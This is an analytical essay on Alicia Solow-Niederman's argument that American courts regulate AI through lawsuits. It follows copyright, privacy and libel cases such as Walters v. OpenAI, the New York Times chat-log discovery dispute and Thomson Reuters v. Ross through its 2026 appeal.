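# Alicia Solow-Niederman's "Do Cases Generate Bad AI Law?" and the regulation of AI through lawsuits

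## The essay's question and its claim that courts already regulate AI

Alicia Solow-Niederman's *Do Cases Generate Bad AI Law?* examines what happens when judges, rather than legislators, settle how companies may build and sell artificial intelligence. Solow-Niederman, who teaches law at George Washington University, published the essay in the spring 2024 volume (volume 25) of the *Columbia Science and Technology Law Review*. It covers events up to mid-January 2024 and focuses on a wave of American lawsuits over generative AI systems, which produce text, images or computer code after training on vast numbers of existing examples. Authors, artists, programmers and ordinary internet users were suing the makers of these systems, and Congress had passed no general law on the matter. Solow-Niederman claims that the courts hearing these suits were already regulating AI, and that people who work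 on AI policy were wrong not to count this as regulation. She calls the process "AI adjudication", meaning that courts decide particular disputes about AI, not that AI decides the cases.

### How a court makes law

Jeffrey Rachlinski, in *Bottom-Up versus Top-Down Lawmaking* (2006), distinguishes two ways of making law. A legislature works from the top down by passing statutes, which set general rules for future disputes. A court works from the bottom up by deciding one dispute at a time, and the law judges build this way is called common law.

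A 1916 case shows how a court can make rules by deciding a single dispute. Donald MacPherson was driving his Buick when a wheel collapsed. He had bought the car from a dealer and had no contract with the manufacturer, which under the older rule would usually have defeated his claim. New York's highest court let him recover from Buick anyway, reasoning that a manufacturer who can foresee danger from a carelessly made product owes care to the people who will use it. That reasoning also covered many other manufacturers. Frederick Schauer makes the general point in *Do Cases Make Bad Law?* (2006) that a reason is always broader than the decision it supports, so a court that gives reasons and expects later courts to take them seriously is making rules.

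Those reasons affect later cases through precedent. In *Judges as Rulemakers* (2006), Emily Sherwin describes how a later judge reads the earlier opinions, works out what rule the earlier court intended, and applies it if the new facts fall within it. Whether the judge must follow the earlier decision depends on which court made it. On a question of federal law, such as copyright, the Supreme Court's decisions bind every other court, and a federal appeals court's decisions bind the trial courts in its region. A federal trial judge's ruling binds the parties, but other judges are free to disagree with it, though they may find it persuasive.

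Most of the early AI suits concern copyright, and many of them are likely to turn on a defence called fair use, which permits some copying without the owner's permission. American judges developed it in the nineteenth century, and Congress wrote it into the Copyright Act of 1976. The Act directs courts to consider four factors:

- the purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial;
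- the nature of the copyrighted work (a novel generally gets more protection than a table of facts);
- how much of the work the user took, and how important that part was;
- the effect of the use on the market for the work, or on its value.

Congress did not specify how to weight or combine these factors. A judge has to weigh them together on the facts of each case, and two careful judges can reach different conclusions.

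### The argument behind the title

Solow-Niederman adapted her title from Schauer's, and Schauer was arguing against Oliver Wendell Holmes, the legal theorist who later sat on the Supreme Court. In 1870 Holmes had praised the common law for deciding the case first and working out the principle later. The usual defence of this approach is that a judge with a real dispute to settle can see what a rule will do, while a legislator has to guess. Holmes made an exception for dramatic cases, which press the judge towards a result that may serve later cases badly. "Great cases like hard cases make bad law," he wrote in a 1904 dissent.

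Schauer suspects that the exception covers ordinary cases too. A judge who writes a rule has to imagine all the disputes it will govern, but she can see only the one in her courtroom in detail. Psychologists have found that people judge how common something is by how easily an example comes to mind, which they call the availability heuristic. Someone buying insurance the week after a hurricane, for example, will overestimate the chance of another in the next ten years. In anchoring, people start from the first figure or example they meet and adjust too little away from it, which is why car dealers want to name the opening price. Warning people about anchoring does little to reduce it. In a related effect called issue framing, the features that stand out in one example influence what people look for in the next.

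Courts also face a pressure that most rule-makers don't, because they must decide a particular case. Judges want to reach the right result for the people in front of them, and Schauer thinks they often announce whichever rule gets there most directly. His main example is *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964). An Alabama city commissioner had won $500,000 from the newspaper over trivial errors in an advertisement by civil rights leaders. The Supreme Court threw out the award and held that public officials suing for libel must prove that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored the possibility. Schauer argues that the same justices would almost certainly have written a different rule if they had simply been asked to write one for libel suits by public officials, though he does not say the rule they chose is wrong.

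That may well be so, but nobody can test how 1964 might have gone differently. Schauer admits that the bias he describes may have influenced his choice of examples, and he offers them only as proof that the distortion can happen. Better evidence comes from an experiment by Keith Holyoak and Dan Simon that Rachlinski reports. The researchers varied what they told participants about a defendant's character, then asked whether the defendant should be liable for allegedly defamatory posts on an internet bulletin board. The character information affected the verdicts, as one would expect, but it also affected participants' answers to the general question of whether an internet bulletin board is like a newspaper. Legal rules depend on general questions of that sort. Rachlinski leaves open whether judges are affected in the same way.

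Sherwin accepts most of this but still thinks Schauer is too severe. A judge trained in the traditional method reads old cases before deciding a new one, looking for a binding rule or at least an analogy. Sherwin is sceptical of reasoning by analogy, but she argues that the search brings other sets of facts to the judge's mind, and that one or two contrary examples may be enough to reduce the influence of the case at hand. This is a good point, though it depends on there being suitable old cases. Judges in the AI suits had some, such as the 2015 appeals court ruling that Google could scan library books to make them searchable, but none about a machine that writes.

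It would also be unfair to compare real courts with ideal legislatures. Rachlinski's example of legislative failure is Love Canal, a neighbourhood in Niagara Falls, New York, where buried chemical waste leaked into basements and gardens in the late 1970s. Congress responded with a statute on abandoned waste sites that, in his view, fitted Love Canal and not much else. It was designed for cases with a solvent polluter whom the government could easily find, and its cleanup standards suited family homes but were wasteful on empty land. He argues that courts have less room for this kind of error because they can order only simple remedies and because many of them see the same problem from different sides. Contrary to the usual advice, he concludes that courts may be better at dealing with vivid disasters, and legislatures at dealing with long-standing problems that require gathering data and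 balancing interests. Generative AI doesn't fit neatly into either category, because it arrived suddenly and with vivid grievances, but dividing its gains between authors and developers looks like a balancing problem.

In *The Trouble with Cases*, Schauer and the economist Zeckhauser (2009) observe that American legislators increasingly write statutes in response to one notorious event, and often name them after a victim. The Brady Law on gun control, for example, is named after President Reagan's press secretary, who was shot during an attempt on Reagan's life, although gun control is mostly aimed at professional criminals and domestic violence. A statute written this way can go wrong for the same reason as a judge's rule, but a legislature can avoid the problem by studying the whole field first, whereas a court always has a particular case before it. Like Schauer in 2006, they still decline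 to say which method is better overall.

### Why lawsuits count as regulation

Writers on AI policy tend to present rules made in advance and liability after the event as separate options. Solow-Niederman thinks this division leaves out a lot, and says her own earlier work helped reinforce it. She argues in two main steps that lawsuits regulate, and she answers an objection.

Solow-Niederman's argument begins with the point that when a court adopts a general principle to settle a dispute, it makes law for other people. She adds that this effect is stronger when the court lays down a firm rule, and weaker when it announces a vague standard or when later courts feel free to ignore the principle.

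Lawsuits can also influence people who are not in court. A company that sees a competitor lose a negligence suit may change its own product without being ordered to. Schauer and Zeckhauser give the example of the verdict against McDonald's over a customer's coffee burns. They suspect that coffee became cooler across America afterwards, even at restaurants that knew how unlikely such a verdict was. That change would not have required an appeals court to announce a rule. They also note that this kind of influence distorts in its own way, because restaurants hear about the enormous award but not about the suits that judges dismissed or the billions of hot drinks that hurt nobody.

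Solow-Niederman argues that judges in copyright cases do more than apply law Congress has already made, even though most of the AI suits rest on a statute. Relying on the copyright scholar Shyamkrishna Balganesh, she calls the Copyright Act a "common law statute", meaning legislation so open-ended that judges must supply much of its content. The standard example is the Sherman Act of 1890, which bans contracts "in restraint of trade". The Supreme Court, not Congress, worked out that this forbids price-fixing. In copyright, judges must decide where an unprotected idea ends and its protected expression begins, and they must apply fair use. The House of Representatives report on the 1976 Act directly supports her view, since it disclaims any wish "to freeze the doctrine in the statute" and leaves courts free to adapt fair use case by case.

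This reply is convincing on fair use but less so on the rest of the Act, parts of which are as definite as any regulation. Congress set the range of damages that a copyright owner can claim per work without proving any loss. For a company that has copied a very large number of books, that range may matter as much as anything a judge says about fair use, so some of the pressure that AI companies feel in court comes from the top down.

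A larger difficulty is the breadth of the word "regulation". Solow-Niederman takes her definition from the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig, for whom it means "the constraining effect of some action, or policy", whether or not anyone intended the effect. She reserves the term "public regulation" for top-down regulation by the state. On Lessig's definition, almost any serious lawsuit regulates, because merely filing one counts if it makes a company more careful. But a hostile newspaper article or a rise in the price of computer chips also regulates AI on this definition.

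Regulation could be defined more narrowly, as a general rule that a public body lays down to steer conduct and that binds people who took no part in the proceedings. An appeals court ruling on whether AI training is fair use would meet this definition, or come very close, since the judges would know that a whole industry would follow what they wrote. A trial judge's ruling would meet it only in part, because no other judge has to follow it. A settlement may cost the defendant a fortune and frighten its competitors, but it would not meet the definition because it announces no rule. Solow-Niederman partly concedes the point in a footnote, where she grants that a court's decision might make no law if later courts gave precedent no weight.

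By this measure, the essay was premature in saying that courts already regulate AI. In January 2024 no court had decided whether training a generative model is fair use. Most rulings in these suits were on motions to dismiss, in which a defendant asks the judge to throw out claims before anyone examines the evidence. Such rulings do decide which kinds of complaints about AI can go forward in court, and Solow-Niederman is right that this matters. Judges also showed signs of converging without any duty to do so, which is a weak kind of rule-making. In late 2023 two judges in the same California district, one in a suit by artists against Stability AI and the other in a suit by writers against Meta, made similar statements about "substantial similarity", the judge-made test of whether one work is close enough to another to infringe it.

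Under the narrower definition, then, her claim holds only as a claim about where the suits were heading. Her practical advice still holds, since it depends only on the premise that lawsuits change what AI companies do and that legislators should plan with this in mind.

### Fourteen lawsuits

The essay draws its examples mainly from fourteen private suits over generative AI filed in American courts by 1 October 2023. Solow-Niederman began with her university's AI Litigation Database, leaving out one British case and one based on the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how federal agencies act. She then searched court records for suits against seven companies (Alphabet, GitHub, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Stability AI) and for any that contained the words "generative AI". She excluded the one additional suit this search found, which a judge had already dismissed, and another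 that the plaintiffs had withdrawn. At least five more suits followed by January 2024, including one by the *New York Times* against Microsoft and OpenAI and one by Universal Music against Anthropic.

Solow-Niederman's sample of fourteen suits is small, and less varied than the number suggests, because several of the complaints against OpenAI and Meta are nearly copies of one another. The fourteen exclude *Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence* because it dates from 2020 and concerns a legal search engine, though she relies heavily on it when discussing the dangers of early rulings. She is open about these limits, and writes that the suits are meant to illustrate the merits and faults of judge-made AI law, not to provide a comprehensive survey. Still, she hopes to infer trends in AI disputes generally from the first few to reach court, the kind of inference Schauer warns judges about.

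From these suits and the older scholarship she draws up two sides of an account. In favour of making AI law through cases:

- A concrete dispute can yield a better-fitted rule than speculation about the future, and shows the judge how the technology affected an actual person.
- A suit can turn a private grievance into a public issue, even if the plaintiff loses.
- Litigation can force secretive companies to disclose information that legislators need.
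- Courts may be the only practical route when a legislature is deadlocked.

Against it:

- The facts of one case may be odd, and the rule may reach well beyond them.
- An early decision can steer later ones that it does not really fit.
- The suits come disproportionately from well-resourced plaintiffs and end up before a few courts.
- Existing law looks for a definite injury to an individual, and many of the harms that people fear from AI are diffuse or collective.

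Solow-Niederman answers the title's question by saying that cases can make good and bad law "all at once". She does not conclude that AI disputes should be taken out of the courts, which she thinks would be impossible anyway, and she notes that legislatures have "their own political and procedural pathologies". She wants lawmakers to write statutes with the known weaknesses of lawsuits in mind, and judges to make up for what statutes miss. She also suggests, counterintuitively, that more lawsuits may be part of the remedy for bad law made through litigation.

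## Privacy and libel suits, and what lawsuits make companies disclose

Most of the fourteen suits concern copyright, but a few plaintiffs alleged that an AI company had collected their personal information or that a chatbot had made up a damaging story about them. In September 2023 a project manager using the initials A.T. sued OpenAI in a federal court in northern California. He proposed a class action, in which a few named people sue on behalf of everyone with the same claim. He alleged that OpenAI had scraped personal data from the internet, copying it automatically and in bulk without anyone's consent, and used it to train ChatGPT.

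Solow-Niederman uses this suit to show how a concrete dispute can help a judge. A.T. had posted his political views on social media and given technical advice online based on his work. A judge could use these details to ask whether OpenAI had injured this man by taking these posts, on this scale, without his permission.

Solow-Niederman also feared that judges would rarely reach the merits of privacy claims. A plaintiff in federal court needs standing, which requires a concrete injury of their own. Someone who has lost money can easily show one, but someone whose old posts have gone into a training set usually can't point to any resulting harm. She relies on the privacy scholars Daniel Solove and Danielle Citron, who argue that courts tend to recognize only "visceral and vested" harms.

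Her evidence from the fourteen suits is *Doe 1 v. GitHub*, in which anonymous programmers sued over Copilot, a code-writing tool trained on publicly posted software. In May 2023 the judge dismissed their privacy claims for lack of standing because they had not identified any specific private information that the companies had misused. The programmers left those claims out of their next complaint. The case is weaker support for her point than it first appears, because the programmers, unlike A.T., gave no details of a loss of privacy that the judge could have found too intangible.

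A.T. never got a ruling on whether they were enough. Judge Vince Chhabria dismissed the 204-page complaint in his case, by then renamed *Cousart v. OpenAI*, in a two-page order on 24 May 2024. Brittain (2024) reported in *OpenAI, Microsoft defeat US consumer-privacy lawsuit for now* that Chhabria objected to "swaths of unnecessary and distracting allegations" that made it nearly impossible to tell whether the legal claims were adequate. He reminded the plaintiffs that they were in a court, not at a town hall, and allowed them to amend the complaint. They declined and asked him to close the case.

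So the fear about standing went untested, and the hope for detail met an obstacle the essay does not discuss. Lawyers who want a complaint to start a public debate have reason to include everything, even though the judge who has to rule on it wants most of it left out. In June 2024 the judge in *J.L. v. Alphabet*, a similar suit against Google, dismissed it on similar grounds. The plaintiffs came back with a single copyright claim and no privacy claims.

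Later privacy suits had not done much better by the end of 2025. In January 2025, for example, users filed a proposed class action over changes to LinkedIn's privacy policy and dropped it nine days later. Solow-Niederman (2026), in *AI and Doctrinal Collapse*, describes the legal costs that privacy law imposes on AI developers as minimal. She is probably right, but the evidence is limited and consists largely of badly drafted or abandoned complaints.

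A.T. would have faced another obstacle even if he had shown standing. American law generally gives little protection to information once a person has made it public, and even recent state privacy statutes, such as California's and Colorado's, exclude "publicly available" information. Two suits still pending in December 2025 may avoid this problem. In *Thele v. Google*, the plaintiffs allege that Google secretly switched on its Gemini AI for users of Gmail, Chat and Meet, which let it track their private communications. Google replied publicly that it does not train Gemini on Gmail content. The other suit concerns Otter.AI, which sells an automated note-taker for meetings. Emails and meetings are not public as A.T.'s posts were, so these plaintiffs have an easier argument. For the same reason, a win for them would do little to help people whose public posts ended up in a training set.

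### The libel suit over a false summary

*Walters v. OpenAI* began in May 2023, when the journalist Fred Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit that the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group, had just brought. ChatGPT falsely stated that Mark Walters, a radio host and gun-rights advocate, was accused of embezzling money from the foundation. Riehl did not publish the claim, but Walters sued OpenAI for libel in a Georgia state court.

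OpenAI moved the case to federal court. Federal courts can hear a claim under state law if the two sides are citizens of different states, and a limited liability company counts here as a citizen of every state where any of its members (in effect, its owners) is a citizen. OpenAI is a group of such companies. In September 2023 the federal judge found that OpenAI had not shown its members' citizenship, and ordered it to "affirmatively identify by name each member" and give the facts needed to establish where each was a citizen. Two weeks later OpenAI withdrew its request to be in federal court, telling the judge that it was "not in a position to provide further information".

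Solow-Niederman uses this episode to illustrate what she calls the "information-forcing" role of lawsuits. She admits that the order produced no information, but says it shows how litigation can subject private companies to demands for disclosure. It does, but it also shows how a company can escape those demands. The judge wanted the names only to decide whether the case belonged in federal court, so OpenAI could withhold them by returning to state court, though that meant giving up the court it had preferred. A regulator with the legal power to ask who owns OpenAI would not have given it that choice.

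OpenAI then asked the state judge, Tracie Cason, to dismiss the case, and she refused on 11 January 2024, according to a filing in Gwinnett County Superior Court (2025). MediaPost's *OpenAI Must Face Libel Suit Over Chatbot Fabrication, Judge Rules* noted that she gave no reasons beyond having reviewed the file and the law. She ruled just as the essay was going to press, and for a while it seemed that an American jury might decide whether an AI company can commit libel.

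On 19 May 2025, Cason granted OpenAI summary judgment, which allows a judge to rule without a trial when no important fact is in dispute. Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025), a law firm's summary of the case, lists three grounds for the decision.

Judge Cason first held that the output was not defamatory. The test under Georgia law is whether a reader could reasonably have taken the statement to describe actual facts, and Cason applied it to a reader in Riehl's position. OpenAI had repeatedly warned him in disclaimers that ChatGPT makes mistakes. ChatGPT had also responded that it could not open the link he supplied and had no information from the period when the foundation filed its case. Goldman adds in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* that Riehl sat on the foundation's board, found the accusation suspicious, and knew within ninety minutes that it was false.

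Cason also found that OpenAI was not at fault. The ABA Journal reported that she saw neither negligence nor "actual malice", the standard from *New York Times v. Sullivan* that requires a knowing or reckless falsehood. She observed that holding OpenAI liable just because ChatGPT can make errors would be strict liability, or liability without fault, which libel law does not allow. The last ground was damages, as Walters did not seek compensation for any actual loss. It is hard to see what loss he could have claimed, since the only known reader did not believe the story.

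The result was predictable on these facts, and the libel scholar Eugene Volokh had already concluded in 2023 that Walters was unlikely to win. It is less clear how far the reasoning extends. If a general disclaimer is enough to stop any chatbot output from being defamatory, AI companies have very little to fear from libel law. But the reader in Walters's case was an insider with good reasons to doubt the output, and a plaintiff whose employer had believed a false accusation and acted on it could fairly argue that the case was different. Cason's ruling also doesn't bind any other court.

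### Twenty million conversations

The *New York Times*'s copyright suit against OpenAI and Microsoft is a much stronger test of the claim about information. The Times alleges that both the training of ChatGPT and its answers infringe the newspaper's copyright, so it wanted to see the answers users had received. It could ask for them in discovery, the stage of a lawsuit at which each side must hand over relevant information. By the height of the dispute over this request, the courts had brought this suit and others against OpenAI together in one federal court in New York.

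The first dispute was over preserving evidence. OpenAI resisted what it called a "carte blanche, preserve everything request", citing its users' wishes and privacy laws around the world. On 13 May 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang, who handles discovery in the case, ordered the company to preserve ChatGPT's output logs, including those it would otherwise have deleted. Two days later OpenAI asked her to reconsider, arguing that the order made it disregard its users' privacy and was "wholly disproportionate to the needs of the case". It also argued its case publicly in a June post explaining how it was handling user data in response to the Times's demands.

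By the autumn the parties were fighting over 20 million conversations, which OpenAI was to strip of identifying details before handing over. Wang ordered OpenAI to produce them. On 12 November OpenAI asked her to reconsider, saying that the logs belonged to users "whose private thoughts and confidential business information" the lawsuit might expose. The same day it published a post titled "Fighting the New York Times' Invasion of User Privacy". Soon afterwards it told Wang that removing identifying details would not solve every privacy problem. She refused to change her order, and on 10 December OpenAI took its objection to the district judge, Sidney Stein, arguing that Wang had not properly considered people who were not parties to the case. Stein upheld the order in January 2026.

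OpenAI's self-interest didn't make its privacy argument a bad one. People tell chatbots about their illnesses, marriages and legal troubles, and a conversation can identify its author even with the name removed. No lawyer represented these users in the case. But the Times probably couldn't find out how often ChatGPT reproduces its articles without examining a large sample of ChatGPT's output, and OpenAI held the only copy.

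In the Times's suit, the court compelled OpenAI to hand over 20 million conversations that it badly wanted to keep. No regulator had obtained anything comparable for the Times. But material produced in discovery goes to the other side's lawyers and experts, usually under an order that limits what they may do with it. The public sees it only if a party files it with the court and the judge does not seal it, or if it comes out at trial. Legislators therefore can't use the conversations, at least until a judge or an expert reports what was in them. Most of what the public learned from the dispute came from the court's orders and OpenAI's explanations of how it treats deleted chats.

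Companies also resist disclosing the rest of the record. In *Tremblay v. OpenAI*, a suit by authors, OpenAI resisted producing one of the datasets behind GPT-4, arguing in part that it was "proprietary". When music publishers challenged the confidentiality labels Anthropic had put on its documents, Anthropic answered that revealing specific training datasets "would cause serious competitive harm", and that publicising some of the records could violate its users' privacy.

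Solow-Niederman anticipated this problem in 2024. She proposed ensuring that incentives to settle, or to block disclosure during a case, do not stop the public from benefiting from what a lawsuit uncovers, but she gave the idea one sentence and did not say who should carry it out. A judge could demand better reasons before sealing a document, but has little power over a settlement between two willing parties, and a plaintiff who has found something embarrassing may be paid more for keeping quiet about it. A general rule in favour of openness would also treat training sets and the chat logs alike, even though secrecy about a training set mainly protects the company, while secrecy about users' conversations protects the users. Her other suggestion is more practical. If information that a court asks for turns out to be useful, legislators can pass a law requiring every company to disclose it,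 so that disclosure does not depend on someone suing and refusing to settle.

### Public when scraped, private when requested

By 2026 Solow-Niederman saw these disputes as part of a larger pattern. OpenAI defends its training by saying that it used "publicly available internet materials". This argument is part of its fair use defence under copyright law, and under privacy law it helps OpenAI counter the objection that the information was personal. But OpenAI calls the training data proprietary when plaintiffs ask to see it, and cites its users' privacy when they ask for chat logs. Google, by contrast, told one court that plaintiffs had no privacy reason to withhold their email addresses, since they had already given them to Google when they signed up for its services.

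Solow-Niederman blames the structure of the law as well as the companies. Copyright and privacy law both govern data, but they have different purposes. Copyright gives authors a reason to create by granting them property rights they can sell. American privacy law tries to give people control over information about themselves, mainly through "notice and choice," in which a company publishes a privacy policy and anyone who uses the service counts as having agreed to it. She uses the term "inter-regime doctrinal collapse" for what happens when two bodies of law cover the same thing, the line between them blurs, and their purposes cannot be reconciled. She does not think this is always harmful. For example, the Federal Trade Commission built much of its privacy work out of consumer protection law, and she regards that as a lawful and flexible adaptation.

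The problem with AI is that privacy law is much weaker than copyright law. Developers can lose a great deal of money and public goodwill in copyright suits, but have so far lost very little from privacy claims. They therefore have a reason to acquire data in ways that satisfy copyright law and take advantage of weak privacy law. Solow-Niederman identifies two such ways.

Under the "buy" tactic, a developer licenses content from another business. Google and OpenAI have both licensed content from Reddit, a discussion site where people post about chronic illness and infertility, among other things. The licence removes the copyright risk and lets the developer say that it pays for what it uses. The people who wrote the posts have no part in the deal. Because they agreed to Reddit's terms and wrote in public, the law mostly treats them as having given up their privacy interest, though few of them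 can have expected to help train a chatbot. Reddit says licensing lets it impose "meaningful guardrails" that protect its users, an argument that developers who scrape the posts can't make.

Companies using the "ask" tactic ask users directly for their data, through terms of service that few users read. Solow-Niederman cites 2025 research by Jennifer King and colleagues, who found that all six American chatbot developers they examined trained on users' conversations by default. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI let people opt out, at least in part, but Meta gave most American users no way to do so except by leaving its services.

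Both tactics favour companies that are already large. A start-up may not be able to afford a licence from a major platform, and asking users works best for a company that has many of them. Meta has more than three billion, so it is far better placed than Nvidia, which sells chips to other businesses. Users can sometimes push back, as when Adobe and SoundCloud clarified or changed their terms after artists protested, but an amateur with no following has little leverage.

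Solow-Niederman proposes that courts adopt a rebuttable "anti-switching" presumption. A company could not make incompatible claims at different points in a lawsuit unless it gave the judge a good enough reason. She also wants judges to ask openly whether copyright's purpose or privacy's has the stronger claim on the facts. Her model is *X Corp. v. Bright Data*, a 2024 scraping case. The judge held that federal copyright law displaced X's state-law claims, but added that the outcome might be different for a claim meant to protect users' privacy. She acknowledges that this approach may lead judges to make policy and may lock in today's understanding of each field.

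Stacy-Ann Elvy, reviewing the article for Jotwell in February 2026, called it an "impressive contribution" and found its account of the two tactics convincing. Jotwell publishes scholars' recommendations of work they admire, so her praise is weak evidence that the account is right.

Many of the positions Solow-Niederman describes may be compatible. The pages in a training set may all be public even if the way a company chose, cleaned and combined them is a trade secret. A company can also consistently say that a newspaper's website is public and a user's chat logs are not. She accepts that the privacy concerns about the logs are serious, but objects to companies raising privacy only when it suits them. That criticism is fair, but a judge applying her presumption would have to find an actual contradiction, and might not find many. American courts can already use judicial estoppel to stop a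 party that has won on one position from adopting the opposite one. Her presumption would go further by applying to contradictions before the party had won anything, but it would not cover what companies say in blog posts.

Her proposal to strengthen federal privacy law would address more of the problem. It would make "buy" and "ask" more expensive, and it would let people like A.T. sue without having to show the kind of injury that courts already recognise. She does not endorse a particular bill, but she thinks reform should start by addressing the law's reliance on individual consent and its assumption that people have no privacy interest in what they post publicly.

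## How one unusual case can shape the rule for others: Thomson Reuters v. Ross and Getty v. Stability AI

Solow-Niederman worries that the odd details of one AI lawsuit will influence a rule that later governs many others, and she illustrates this with a picture of a football match. Getty Images, which licenses photographs, sued Stability AI in Delaware in February 2023 over Stable Diffusion, a system that makes images from written descriptions. In its complaint, Getty put one of its photographs next to a similar image from Stable Diffusion. The generated image shows a player's leg bending unnaturally, two players' arms running together, and a blurred version of Getty's watermark.

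A judge who found the image ugly might think worse of Stability's copying, even though ugliness is not part of the test for infringement. The watermark might have the same effect, although it matters mainly to Getty's separate trademark claim over the use of its brand on pictures it did not make. No other generative AI suit at the time included a trademark claim, so a copyright rule influenced by the watermark would fit the other suits badly.

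Solow-Niederman separates the two claims a little too sharply. A Getty watermark on a generated picture is good evidence that the developer trained on Getty's photographs, and a copyright plaintiff has to prove copying. The mangled leg in the picture may also matter to fair use, since few customers would buy such a picture instead of the original. But neither detail helps a judge decide whether training is lawful when the output looks nothing like anyone's photograph.

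Getty had also sued in London, where Mrs Justice Joanna Smith gave judgment in the High Court on 4 November 2025. Getty had dropped its main copyright claims during the trial because it had no evidence that Stability trained the model in the United Kingdom, and Stability had blocked the prompts that produced the offending images. The remaining copyright claim was that the model was itself an infringing copy. Smith rejected it because Stable Diffusion does not store or reproduce the photographs. She did find that some watermarks generated by early versions infringed Getty's trademarks, but called her findings "both historic and extremely limited in scope". In December she gave Getty permission to appeal on the copyright point.

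The watermark therefore counted only where Solow-Niederman thought it should. This is mild evidence that a careful judge can keep the two questions apart, but the claims about generated pictures were no longer in the case when Smith ruled, so the football image was unlikely to mislead her. British law also has no open-ended fair use defence that such an image could influence.

The American suit made less progress. The parties argued for more than two years over whether the Delaware court had authority over the Stability companies. In August 2025, Getty withdrew the case before the court ruled on copyright and filed a new one in northern California.

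### A search engine that wrote nothing

*Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence* is a better test of the essay's argument because the courts have decided it. Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw, a database that American lawyers use to find judicial opinions. Anyone may copy the opinions, but Westlaw's editors add headnotes, short summaries of each opinion's points of law that link to the passages they summarise.

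Three computer science students at the University of Toronto founded Ross after entering a competition to find uses for IBM's Watson computer. They wanted lawyers to be able to ask a question in plain language and get relevant passages from judicial opinions. The appeals court's opinion, *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH; West Publishing Corp v. Ross Intelligence Inc* (Montgomery-Reeves, 2026), explains how Ross built its product.

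To teach its program which passages answer which questions, Ross hired a company called LegalEase, which produced about 25,000 training memos. Each contained a legal question and four to six passages from opinions, labelled as great, good, topical or irrelevant answers. The memo writers used thousands of Westlaw headnotes to frame the questions, and the "great" passage was most often the one that Westlaw had linked to the headnote. Ross converted the memos into a machine-readable format and trained the program on them. When a customer asked a question, the program retrieved passages from a bank of about ten million opinions but did not compose an answer.

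Ross's AI differs from a chatbot trained on novels and newspapers in most of the ways that matter to fair use. Jahner (2026), in *First AI Copyright Appeal's Reach Hinges on Market Impact Issue*, pointed out that Ross's AI was not generative, that headnotes involve relatively little creativity, and that Ross competed with Westlaw more directly than the defendants in the larger suits compete with authors. Ross ran advertisements comparing itself with Westlaw, and some law firms switched. Ross turned to LegalEase after Thomson Reuters refused it a licence, and Thomson Reuters presented this as bad faith.

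Solow-Niederman feared these differences would be overlooked. A later judge might rely on a ruling about headnotes to decide whether a company could train on vast amounts of scraped text, without working through the four fair use factors again. The essay calls this path dependence. She expected companies to react too, perhaps by treating a win for Ross as a "permission slip" to scrape, or by responding to a loss by settling their own cases or giving up on building AI systems. In either case, she wrote, "timing and coincidences" would be regulating AI.

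### How Ross became a precedent

When the essay appeared, Thomson Reuters v. Ross looked unlikely to produce a precedent. Stephanos Bibas, a Third Circuit appeals judge sitting temporarily on the federal district court in Delaware, had ruled in September 2023 that a jury should decide both fair use and whether copyright protected the headnotes. Juries don't give reasons for their verdicts, so a verdict would have settled the dispute but left little for other judges to follow.

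Bibas changed his mind and, on 11 February 2025, decided the fair use question himself, ruling for Thomson Reuters. Brittain (2025) reported his explanation that his earlier ruling "had not gone far enough". Jenner & Block's *Court Decides that Use of Copyrighted Works in AI Training Is Not* (2025) described the new ruling as the first American decision on whether using works to train AI is fair use.

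Bibas started with 2,830 headnotes that Ross's own expert had identified as close to the memo questions but unlike the opinions they summarised. He compared the texts and found that for 2,243 of them no reasonable juror could doubt the copying. He did not think he needed an expert. According to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, he observed that he was "an ordinary user of Westlaw headnotes" and so well placed to judge. That was reasonable here, but few judges could claim similar familiarity with a training set of several trillion words.

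Much of Bibas's fair use analysis concerned whether the copying was transformative, meaning that it served a new purpose or gave the work a different character. He held that it was not, because Ross had used material from a legal research tool to build a competing one. Ross relied on older rulings that let companies copy software while developing compatible products, but Bibas answered that those companies had needed to copy code to reach the ideas inside it, and Ross had no such need. He found that the nature of the work favored Ross because headnotes are not very creative, and that the amount used also favored Ross because its customers never saw the headnotes.

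He treated the market factor as the most important. He found harm because Ross meant its product to replace Westlaw, and because its copying could also damage a potential market for headnotes as AI training data.

The second kind of harm is much easier to apply to other cases, but also to dispute. Anyone who copies without paying deprives the owner of a fee. If that lost fee counted as market harm, the owner would win this factor every time, so courts count only licensing markets that are traditional, reasonable or likely to develop. Thomson Reuters's evidence of a market was that Ross had paid a third party after failing to get a licence. At the appeal hearing, according to the law firm Sterne Kessler, Ross replied that it was "the only one" using headnotes for AI. Thomson Reuters also did not want to sell its headnotes to a competitor, and had used them to train its own AI search function.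 It lost customers to Ross, but it is hard to see how Ross harmed a licensing market that Thomson Reuters did not want to enter.

Bibas knew that people outside the case would be reading. "Only non-generative AI is before me today," he noted.

### The appeal

At the parties' request, Bibas let the Third Circuit review his rulings before the rest of the case went to trial. Timing then mattered in the way the essay had predicted. A 2020 lawsuit against a company that had closed in early 2021 became the first case on AI training and fair use to be argued in a federal appeals court.

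The parties and their supporters did little to confine the case to its facts. Tushnet and four other law professors filed a brief arguing that training is fair use (*A couple of Third Circuit amicus briefs*, 2025). The AI Coalition for Data Integrity and writers' groups urged the court to recognise "market dilution", the theory that a flood of AI-generated works can harm human authors even when none of those works copies theirs. Ross's search engine generated no works, so it could not have diluted the market. According to Bloomberg Law's *Ross Invokes Anthropic National Security Clash in Fair Use Case* (2026), Ross told the court in March 2026 that fair use in AI training was "paramount" to national security, and pointed to filings by Anthropic against the Defense Department. Schauer worried that judges generalise too readily from the case in front of them, and here the litigants were asking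 them to generalise.

Ross's lawyer opened the hearing on 11 June 2026 by arguing that *ASTM v. UpCodes* required the judges to reverse Bibas, according to the transcript published by the Third Circuit (2026). The court had unanimously decided that case, a dispute over technical standards posted online, in April.

The appeals court affirmed the ruling on 29 September. Judge Tamika Montgomery-Reeves wrote that the appeal seemed to concern the future of legal AI but was "no more than an ordinary copyright case". She found that the headnotes had the "creative spark" that copyright requires, and that Ross's use was unfair because it "aspired to be a direct competitor" and used them for "a highly similar purpose". That phrase echoes the Supreme Court's 2023 decision in *Warhol v. Goldsmith*, which held that a commercial use is hard to justify when it shares the original's purpose. Montgomery-Reeves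 also noted that Ross's AI was not generative and created no new expression.

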